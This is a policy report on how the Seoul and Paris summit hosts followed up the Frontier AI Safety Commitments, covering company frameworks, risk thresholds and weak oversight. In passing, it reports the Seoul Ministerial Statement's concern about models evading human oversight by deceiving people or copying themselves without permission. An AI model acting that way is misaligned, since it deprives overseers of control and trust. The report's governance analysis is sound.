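# How the hosts of the Seoul and Paris AI summits followed up the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

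## What the companies promised in Seoul and who could check it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges by AI companies about the most severe risks of their most advanced models. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks, where it would set limits and what it would do if it reached them. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

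The summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. Much of the discussion was about testing. In the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that until then only the companies had tested new models, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". Britain launched an AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) to test models itself. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit.

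Four major developers had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. In late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The sixteen original signatories, by the country of their headquarters, were:

| Country | Signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
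| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| China | Zhipu.ai |
| France | Mistral AI |

Four more companies joined later. Samsung and IBM also signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate pledge on responsible development that is easy to confuse with the commitments. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported both.

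### Three outcomes, eight commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V concern managing risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern transparency to outsiders.

Three of the first five commitments are fairly general. Under Commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under III, they explain how they will find and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Under V, they keep investing in their ability to do all this.

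The other commitments depend on Commitment II. Under it, each company undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to assess whether a model has breached them and to monitor how close it is. The commitment does not specify who judges what is intolerable, but since the companies set the thresholds, the natural reading is that each decides for itself. "Trusted actors" should have some input, and each company should explain how it arrived at each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A company may base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The one constraint on the form of a threshold is in the definitions at the end: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The definitions do not specify who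 should be able to make that assessment.

Meta's framework, one of those that followed the Seoul commitments, lists among its catastrophic outcomes, for example, a fully automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. An evaluator can at least start to build a test for that, but not for a word like "severe" on its own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks for the research group SaferAI. They gave every framework less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, often because the thresholds relied on words like this.

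Commitment IV is the strongest promise in the document. Companies promised to set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and to develop and deploy it further only if they judged that the remaining risks "would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation could keep the risk down, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because this covers development as well as release, a company could break it with a model it never released. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, gave a narrower account the next day, speaking of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them.

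Commitment VI is short: companies will adhere to I to V, and will assign the roles and resources to do so.

Under VII, the companies also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out I to VI, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments or an appointed body, "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, stressed that this is a test of proportionality, so commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information. On cybersecurity, for instance, Belfield suggested that a company could state publicly whether its protections are good enough to meet the commitments, and tell only its home government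 which security level it has reached and how. The harder cases are training dates, computing power and the contents of training data. Disclosure would help schools, regulators and evaluators prepare, but competitors could infer costs and release plans from it. In practice, the company decides what is proportionate, and the text gives outsiders no one to appeal to.

Commitment VIII commits companies only to explaining "how, if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. A company that admitted no outsiders could comply by saying so. Two signatories have gone well beyond this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning outside reviews of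 whether they follow their own frameworks.

The opening paragraphs also allow the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided that they give their reasons in public updates. A company could therefore raise a threshold, and so tolerate more risk, without breaking the commitments if it explained why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks when revising them, without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a log of changes.

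The commitments create no body to judge compliance, set no standard form or timetable for reporting, and carry no penalty. AISI was not meant to fill these gaps. The British government said, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". When Computer Weekly asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

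Some who welcomed the pledge treated it as a first step towards law. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said that it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI supported the pledge as it stood because he expected it to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That benefit doesn't require enforcement, but it does require documents detailed enough for the public to judge.

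### Home governments

The text gives a specific role only to the companies' home governments, which it defines by the location of a company's headquarters. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments (I). They should take input on thresholds from trusted actors such as home governments, and their thresholds should align with international agreements to which those governments are party (II). Home governments are also among the appropriate recipients of information that a company will not publish (VII).

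Nine of the sixteen companies had the United States as their home government, and none had Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the British announcement listed it jointly with Google, but the signatory in the text itself is Google, which has its headquarters in California. So if Anthropic or Meta judged some detail of its testing too sensitive to publish, the US government had the best claim to see it. Britain and South Korea had secured and announced the promise and could ask about it in public, but they had almost no formal standing with the American companies. "Trusted actors" is a wider term than "home governments", so a company could also share such details with AISI, but this would be voluntary, as pre-release access had been after Bletchley.

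South Korea was in a different position with Naver and Samsung because it was their home government. It could expect them to consult it on thresholds and share information they withheld from the public. France was in the same position with Mistral, and it also hosted the summit that served as Mistral's deadline. But even home governments had little power under the commitments. Most of the references to them are qualified by "as appropriate", and none includes a right to demand a document, inspect a model or veto a release.

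### Publication and adherence

A company can break the Seoul commitments by not publishing a framework with the promised contents, or by publishing one and then not acting as the framework and the commitments require. These failures require quite different evidence to detect.

A hypothetical signatory headquartered in the United States posts a fifteen-page document titled "safety framework" a week before the Paris summit. The document covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the protection of model weights and the work of an internal safety committee, but it contains no threshold.

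Anyone who reads the document can tell, without inside information, that the company published it on time but left it incomplete. Commitment II requires the company to set a point at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain how it chose that point, and the document does neither. The document also can't properly cover Commitment IV, because the processes in IV start when a model meets "pre-defined thresholds".

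The company could reply that it has thresholds but keeps them confidential under VII. This seems weak, since the hosts announced that the frameworks themselves would outline when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". If the company had shared its thresholds privately with American officials, they could confirm that the thresholds exist, but the public could not. The company could also reply that none of its models is frontier AI, which the text limits to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Outsiders could check that roughly by testing the company's public models against the leading ones, but again there is nobody to rule on the answer.

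In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found thresholds based on capabilities in nine of twelve published policies. The other three do not necessarily breach the commitments, which allow other kinds of thresholds.

Adherence is harder to check, especially without a threshold. The invented company set none, so it could release almost anything without visibly breaking IV. If it had instead promised not to release a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a reviewer would have something definite to check, but most of the evidence would be inside the company. Homewood and colleagues sorted the sources that a reviewer might use by confidentiality. Press releases, published reports on models and access to a model through its public interface are open to all. Board minutes and staff interviews are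 moderately confidential. Evaluation results, system logs and monitoring tools, which would show whether the model had crossed the threshold and what the company did next, are highly confidential. An outsider could test the released model, but not a version without its safeguards or a model that the company had built but not released.

Outsiders can see some lapses, chiefly when a company promises to publish something and does not. Stelling and colleagues gave the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They concluded that otherwise, without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell a company with sound practices but thin documents from one with thorough documents but poor practices.

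Even if an audit found that a company had followed its framework, the framework might be too weak to contain the risk. Homewood and colleagues therefore separated reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. They also warned that a compliance review can turn into box-ticking when commitments are vague enough to cover many kinds of behaviour.

### What the governments promised

On 22 May, the second day of the summit, twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented it as the first agreement between countries "to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI.

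The wording the ministers signed is more cautious. In the relevant paragraph, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They do so "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France. The statement never describes the thresholds as "shared". The ministers did not promise to agree on limits by February 2025, and they put no country or institution in charge of the drafting.

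They were more specific about the dangers, saying that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI in their own jurisdictions. Because this role covers deployment and use as well as development, Britain could regulate an American model on sale in Britain within the spirit of the statement, but it would need its own law to do so.

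The governments' thresholds also differed from the companies'. The ministers meant to identify where a risk becomes severe, while the companies had to set the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, which could well be higher. Under commitment II, however, company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, so an agreement among governments on where severe risk begins would have given outsiders a common measure for assessing each framework. It would have had wide reach, because the home governments of fifteen of the sixteen companies that originally signed the commitments also signed the ministers' statement. China, home of Zhipu.ai, took part in the day's discussions but did not sign the statement.

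The Seoul Declaration, which leaders adopted the day before, says less about who would supervise the companies. Ten countries, including Britain, South Korea, France and the United States, adopted it along with the European Union. On the companies' pledges, the declaration says only that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

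## What the hosts did before the deadline and which companies published

Most of the sixteen companies had no safety framework when they signed. By August 2024, according to METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed ones. The other thirteen had until 10 February 2025 to write theirs. Britain's main follow-up was to hold a conference for these companies.

### The San Francisco conference

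AISI ran the conference on 21 and 22 November 2024 with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford. It was open only to about 100 invited guests. In the call for submissions, the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), signatories were invited, but not required, to present all or part of a current or draft framework for feedback. Two months earlier, the UK government had promised slightly more in its press release, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024): "AI developers to set out details of their safety frameworks".

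The call also listed questions under each of the eight commitments, some of them about points the Seoul text had left open. Under Commitment II, on thresholds, AISI asked how anyone could validate a company's thresholds, whether they should depend only on a model's capabilities, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" Under I, it asked how current evaluations might miss risks. Under III and IV, it asked how to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and how much security different models need against theft. Under V, it asked how frameworks would have to change once models could pose intolerable risks, and under VI, what AI companies could learn from internal governance in other industries. Under VII and VIII, it asked which information should go to the public, to selected groups or only to governments, and how to build up an industry of outside auditors. AISI also asked what companies without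 a framework were finding difficult and what would help them, but it did not ask any company whether it would meet the deadline.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) put attendance at 100 representatives of signatory companies, academia and civil society, with presentations on 51 accepted papers. The report mentions "several areas of consensus" without listing them. AISI had said it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings, including most of the submissions, but it does not appear to have done so. Unless the authors released their papers themselves, outsiders cannot read what the companies presented or find out what they agreed on.

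Two freedom-of-information replies give some further detail. In the first, *Response* (2024), dated 27 September, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described the main audience as signatories' staff working on the commitments, followed by specialist researchers. Attendees would normally cover their own costs, though DSIT might help individual researchers, but not company employees, with travel. It had not yet settled a budget, and it withheld the names of individual guests as personal data.

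The requester wrote back to ask for the organisations instead. DSIT's second *Response* (2024), on 7 October, named more than forty, including METR, the US AI Safety Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The list includes no public body from South Korea or France, the other two summit hosts. It also includes none of the sixteen signatories, so the replies do not show which of those companies sent anyone. DSIT called the event "a closed one", primarily for signatories.

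All of this suggests that the conference was a drafting workshop. In the press release, the British government described it as a moment for companies to "take stock and share ideas", and did not mention checking whether they were on course. The Centre also gave some companies feedback on their frameworks. There was a reasonable case for this approach. Safety frameworks had existed for barely a year, most signatories had never written one, and public criticism in November might have discouraged companies from showing unfinished drafts.

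Officials could have helped with drafting and still checked whatever frameworks were public on 10 February. Researchers at the Centre had already published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* in September 2024 so that governments, academics and civil society could judge such frameworks. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Neither host seems to have published any grades.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) gave companies further guidance on 5 February 2025, five days before the deadline. It summarised current thinking on how to write an effective framework, covering risk assessment, mitigation and governance. A company starting from scratch could have done little with 38 pages of advice in five days, although it would have been useful for later revisions.

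### South Korea

The South Korean government followed up on a different promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. On 26 November 2024, six Korean companies, including Samsung and Naver, reported on how they were carrying it out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. They covered risk management plans, research and internal governance, which overlap with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But the pledge is broader, and in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) the companies also acknowledge a responsibility for "fostering the AI industry ecosystem". Readers can't tell from a progress report on the pledge whether Samsung or Naver had set a risk threshold.

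South Korea opened its own AI safety institute the next day. The science ministry's press release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea's AI Research Hub* (2024), linked it to what leaders had agreed in Seoul. At the opening, its first head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said the institute would help local companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, 2024). Naver was among the 24 founding members of a consortium attached to the institute. The institute and the consortium planned joint research and development on safety frameworks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. This work could have helped Korean signatories with their own frameworks, but the institute opened less than eleven weeks before the deadline.

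A week after the opening, on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December, suspending his powers. Rishi Sunak, who had chaired the Seoul summit's leaders' session with Yoon, had lost office in July. So when the companies' deadline arrived, neither leader who had secured the promise was in a position to ask about it. The crisis may have made the commitments a lower priority for the South Korean government, but there is no evidence that it stopped a planned check on the companies.

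Neither host is known to have checked compliance before the deadline. Either government could have asked companies about their progress privately, without leaving a public record.

### Four late signatories

On Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, DSIT added new names to the official list. The British government's page for the commitments describes the change only as "additional organisations". MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. This raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DSIT did not respond to MLex's requests for comment.

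It isn't clear whether the deadline applied to companies that joined so close to it. The update was still an obvious opportunity to record which of the original sixteen had published, but the log has only two entries, one for the first publication of the commitments and one for the new names.

### The record by company

The complete list closest to the deadline is in the METR report of March 2025, which lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Of these, Meta published in the week before the summit. The file name of Amazon's framework ends in "final-2-9", which suggests that the company finished it on 9 February, the day before the summit. For several others, the only firm evidence is that their frameworks were out by March.

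When METR updated its report in December 2025, it listed the same twelve companies. The table combines METR's two reports with its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that also includes the companies without a framework.

| Signatories | Around the deadline | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published by August 2024 | Framework, since revised |
| Meta | Published in the week before the summit | Framework |
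| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Published by March 2025 | Framework |
| xAI | Draft only; METR links to a version dated 20 February 2025 | Final framework, August 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Other documents by March 2025 | Other documents |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No framework | No framework |
| Magic, Nvidia (joined February 2025) | Published by March 2025 | Framework |
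| MiniMax, 01.AI (joined February 2025) | No framework | No framework |

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, and six, including France's Mistral, had not. The other two had published something else. IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

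The only clear change in the companies' publication status after March 2025 was that xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version, which was weaker in one respect. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds in August 2025. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. In December, METR still counted xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds, apparently because the final text refers to thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

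### Why the counts differ

METR and the Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, appear to disagree about how well the companies did. Of the original sixteen companies, METR lists ten with frameworks, two with other documents and four with nothing. The Midas Project (2025) said in a press release of 19 February 2025 that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

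The two groups applied different tests. METR recorded whether a company had published a policy for managing severe risks, and warned that listing a document did not mean endorsing its substance. The Midas Project checked for every part of what the companies had promised, so a company could publish on time and still fall short. It also graded each company's quality by letter. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F.

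On that reading, the two sets of figures may be consistent. If the six companies that fell short were IBM, Samsung and the four with no document, the ten published frameworks that METR counted would be the six that the Midas Project passed in full and the four it passed in part. This is a guess, because the press release does not list the six, but it is consistent with the three companies the release names.

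Of the original sixteen companies, twelve published a document of some kind, ten published a framework for severe risks, and six published one that the Midas Project considered complete. How many kept their promise to publish depends on which of these the promise required. The count of six is closest to the wording of the commitments, which specify what a framework should contain, but it also relies most on the judgement of one campaign group.

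Commitment IV, the strongest promise in the document, is to stop developing and deploying a model if mitigations cannot keep a risk below the threshold. METR's December 2025 report found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included both. On this evidence, the other six companies left out at least part of the promise. The six that included both are not the same six that the Midas Project passed, since it put Meta among the companies that fell short.

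Cohere is the hardest case, because METR counts its framework as published but found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. The framework covers risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Cohere said it left out some of the more extreme dangers, including models that copy themselves, because it considers studies of how likely these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity". That view is reasonable, but Commitment II still requires a company to set a threshold for severe risks, and Cohere could have set one for the risks it does accept.

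### What the SaferAI scores measure

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues covered only the twelve companies with frameworks and treated all twelve as having kept the promise to publish. They asked how the frameworks compare with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two further researchers reviewed the scores for consistency.

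Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The Seoul commitments do not require much of what SaferAI looked for, so these scores do not measure compliance with them. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It could do this by copying practices its competitors have already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% against a median of 20%. Under Commitment VI, companies promised to assign roles and resources to risk management, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored nothing for involving internal auditors.

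The scores have weaknesses too. They reward firm wording, so a careful company that writes "may" will score lower than a careless one that writes "will". That is partly why Meta, at 21%, finished just above Google DeepMind, at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

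### Changes in 2026

The companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since published version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

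The institute linked the revisions to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since 1 January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). It is therefore hard to credit the Seoul commitments with the 2026 improvements, at least for American companies, which would have had to publish anyway.

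The six signatories without frameworks show no sign of similar movement. Stelling and colleagues still list all six in a version of their study revised after February 2026: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Three of these are Chinese. Zhang and colleagues describe a separate safety pledge that seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Those companies promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A Seoul signatory that fully honoured such a pledge would still have to publish a framework with thresholds to meet its Seoul commitments.

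## How France handled the commitments at the Paris summit

The companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit, which had a much wider purpose than the two summits before it. France called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its event at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. France divided the preparations into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, including the Seoul commitments, came under trust in AI.

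The Paris summit was also far bigger, with more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries. She thought the larger size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment.

At the end of the first day, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he urged the audience to "choose Europe and France for AI" and said that this was "exactly what this summit is about". He left "smart regulation" for the leaders' meeting the next day. He did not mention the Seoul commitments, although the companies' deadline had arrived that morning.

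Public-interest AI was the other main emphasis. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* argued that a few private companies held too much of the market and that 119 countries took part in none of the major international AI initiatives. It proposed a shared platform for public datasets, open tools and training. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (Wildeford, 2025) put the initial funding for the resulting foundation, Current AI, at $400 million.

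### France's reasons

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes her explaining the summit's new name on a podcast. She said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that after two summits the hosts wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

Bouverot also doubted the risk that an AI system might escape human control, which had been one of the biggest worries at Bletchley. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she told an interviewer shortly before the summit. She described the mood of late 2023, just after ChatGPT had become popular, as "a bit of a science fiction moment".

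She argued that companies had already made enough pledges: "There's already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies." Paris would try to make the existing ones compatible with each other and with regulation, rather than seek new ones. According to the press kit, which gives a fuller version of this argument, governments and companies had launched so many parallel initiatives that smaller firms struggled to navigate them. Developers faced strict demands on paper but loose accountability in practice, because of "the lack of competent control institutions".

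That is a fair description of the Seoul commitments. But Bouverot's argument was, if anything, a reason to check which ones companies had kept, because it is hard to streamline commitments without knowing that.

France also had a strategic motive that made it unlikely to centre its summit on frontier safety. Its national AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired, had given the government a report criticising an American rule that required computing providers to tell the US government when foreign customers train powerful models. Washington had justified the rule by citing the risks of such models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the commission saw it as an attempt to slow foreign developers and reinforce American dominance.

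Many people outside the French government also thought Bletchley had the wrong priorities. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation who attended, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that such talk had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it was not "existential" for a pensioner to lose a health plan because of a faulty algorithm. In *The Paris AI Summit*, written after the Paris meeting, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, although they considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.

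The Paris summit may not have done much better on present harms. Its final statement supported an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work, but these were plans to study the harms, and Caroli found few concrete actions in the statement. Still, Claire Fernandez, director of the digital rights group EDRi, went too far when she told the MLex reporter Frank Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" the harms of AI to people and the environment.

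### The trust track and the panel

French officials said in the press kit that the summit would be an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by leading AI companies. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency, led the trust track, which was responsible for this. More than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies took part.

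The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) confirms that the track covered the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the network of national AI safety institutes, and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The department says the aim was to improve what Bletchley and Seoul had set up, but doesn't report whether companies had kept their promises.

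The only public session known to have dealt with the commitments was a one-hour panel on the morning of 10 February. The European think tank interface supplied one of the speakers. Its notice of the panel, *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), gives the subject as progress on the Seoul commitments and on the Hiroshima AI Process, a separate G7 scheme with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The panel was almost certainly on the official programme, since the notice refers readers to the Élysée's website for the full programme and Hersey reported the speakers' remarks as made to the summit.

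Audrey Plonk of the OECD moderated. The speakers were:

- Takuo Imagawa, a vice-minister in Japan's communications ministry
- Sara Hooker, vice-president of research at Cohere
- John McDermid, a computer science professor at the University of York
- Peter Sarlin, chief executive of AMD Silo AI
- Lisa Soder, a senior policy researcher at interface

Cohere was the only signatory represented. Nobody on the panel spoke for Britain, South Korea or France, or for any signatory's home government.

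*Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) gives the best account of the discussion. Hooker said that Cohere had focused on privacy, security, data and the effects of AI in different languages, while other companies were more interested in "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". She wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the responses. Soder objected to phrases such as "we may decide", which she thought gave citizens and governments too little, and wanted the commitments put into law. Sarlin complained that voluntary pledges further complicated matters for developers.

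The panel discussed the commitments critically, but there is no sign that anyone checked which signatories had published, and neither France nor the OECD appears to have issued any conclusions.

The Hiroshima process was better organised. The week before the summit, the OECD had opened an online platform that publishes developers' answers to a common set of questions so that readers can compare them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had agreed to submit theirs by 15 April, and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on that day. The scheme was voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, but those had no questionnaire, no institution to run them and no public place for the results. France could have proposed all three without asking companies to promise anything new.

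The Paris programme included an hour on the companies' commitments, with a signatory on stage, though some critics have said that the summit ignored the promises altogether. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, slightly overstates the case in saying that the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks. Caroli's claim that none of the companies presented its framework at the event is more accurate, since Hooker's few remarks about Cohere's priorities hardly amounted to a presentation. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, wrote that presentations on company frameworks took place in hotels around Paris, at sessions that participating organisations had hastily arranged.

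At least one company, OpenAI, reported in writing. On 7 February, it published a short post about its plans for Paris (OpenAI, 2025) and a longer report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Most of the report's material on severe risks comes from a framework OpenAI had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Under that framework, OpenAI would release a model only if it scored the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if the score was "high" or lower. Commitment IV requires limits of this sort. OpenAI also promised a revised framework with refined thresholds later in 2025.

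The report does not address the eight Seoul commitments one by one, and much of it covers other matters, such as labelling AI-generated images and a hackathon on clean energy. But an official who wanted to review progress on the commitments could have used it and asked the other signatories for something similar.

### What the final statement says

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and add, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there." They do not name the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, mention the frameworks or say that a deadline had arrived. The wording is equally weak in the French text on the Gendarmerie nationale's website ("nous notons").

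Leaders had also merely "noted" the commitments in the Seoul Declaration, but the companies had only just made them and there was nothing to check. By February 2025 there was something to check, and the drafters knew it. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quotes an early draft in which governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved". That promise later disappeared, along with a mention of the safety institutes' work.

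It isn't known who removed the promise. It had probably gone before the leaders arrived, because the newsletter Transformer leaked a draft the week before, and its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described the final text as identical to that draft. On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that ambitions on human rights, job protections and the environment were shrinking too.

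The statement sets no next step for the company commitments. Its signatories promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They look forward to four events, including a summit in Kigali and a UN conference, at which to "follow up on our commitments". These are the governments' own commitments, however, and the statement does not call for a review of company frameworks at any of the four events.

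Ministers had also planned to propose risk thresholds before the French summit, but the word "threshold" does not appear in the Paris statement, and no government seems to have published a proposal or explained what happened to the work. France shares the blame with Britain and South Korea, since no country was in charge of the drafting. As a result, companies had no agreed government limits to align their own thresholds with.

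Neither Britain nor the United States signed the statement. A British spokesperson said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The second complaint could well cover the dangers the frameworks were meant to manage, but the spokesperson did not mention the company commitments, even though Britain had helped secure them.

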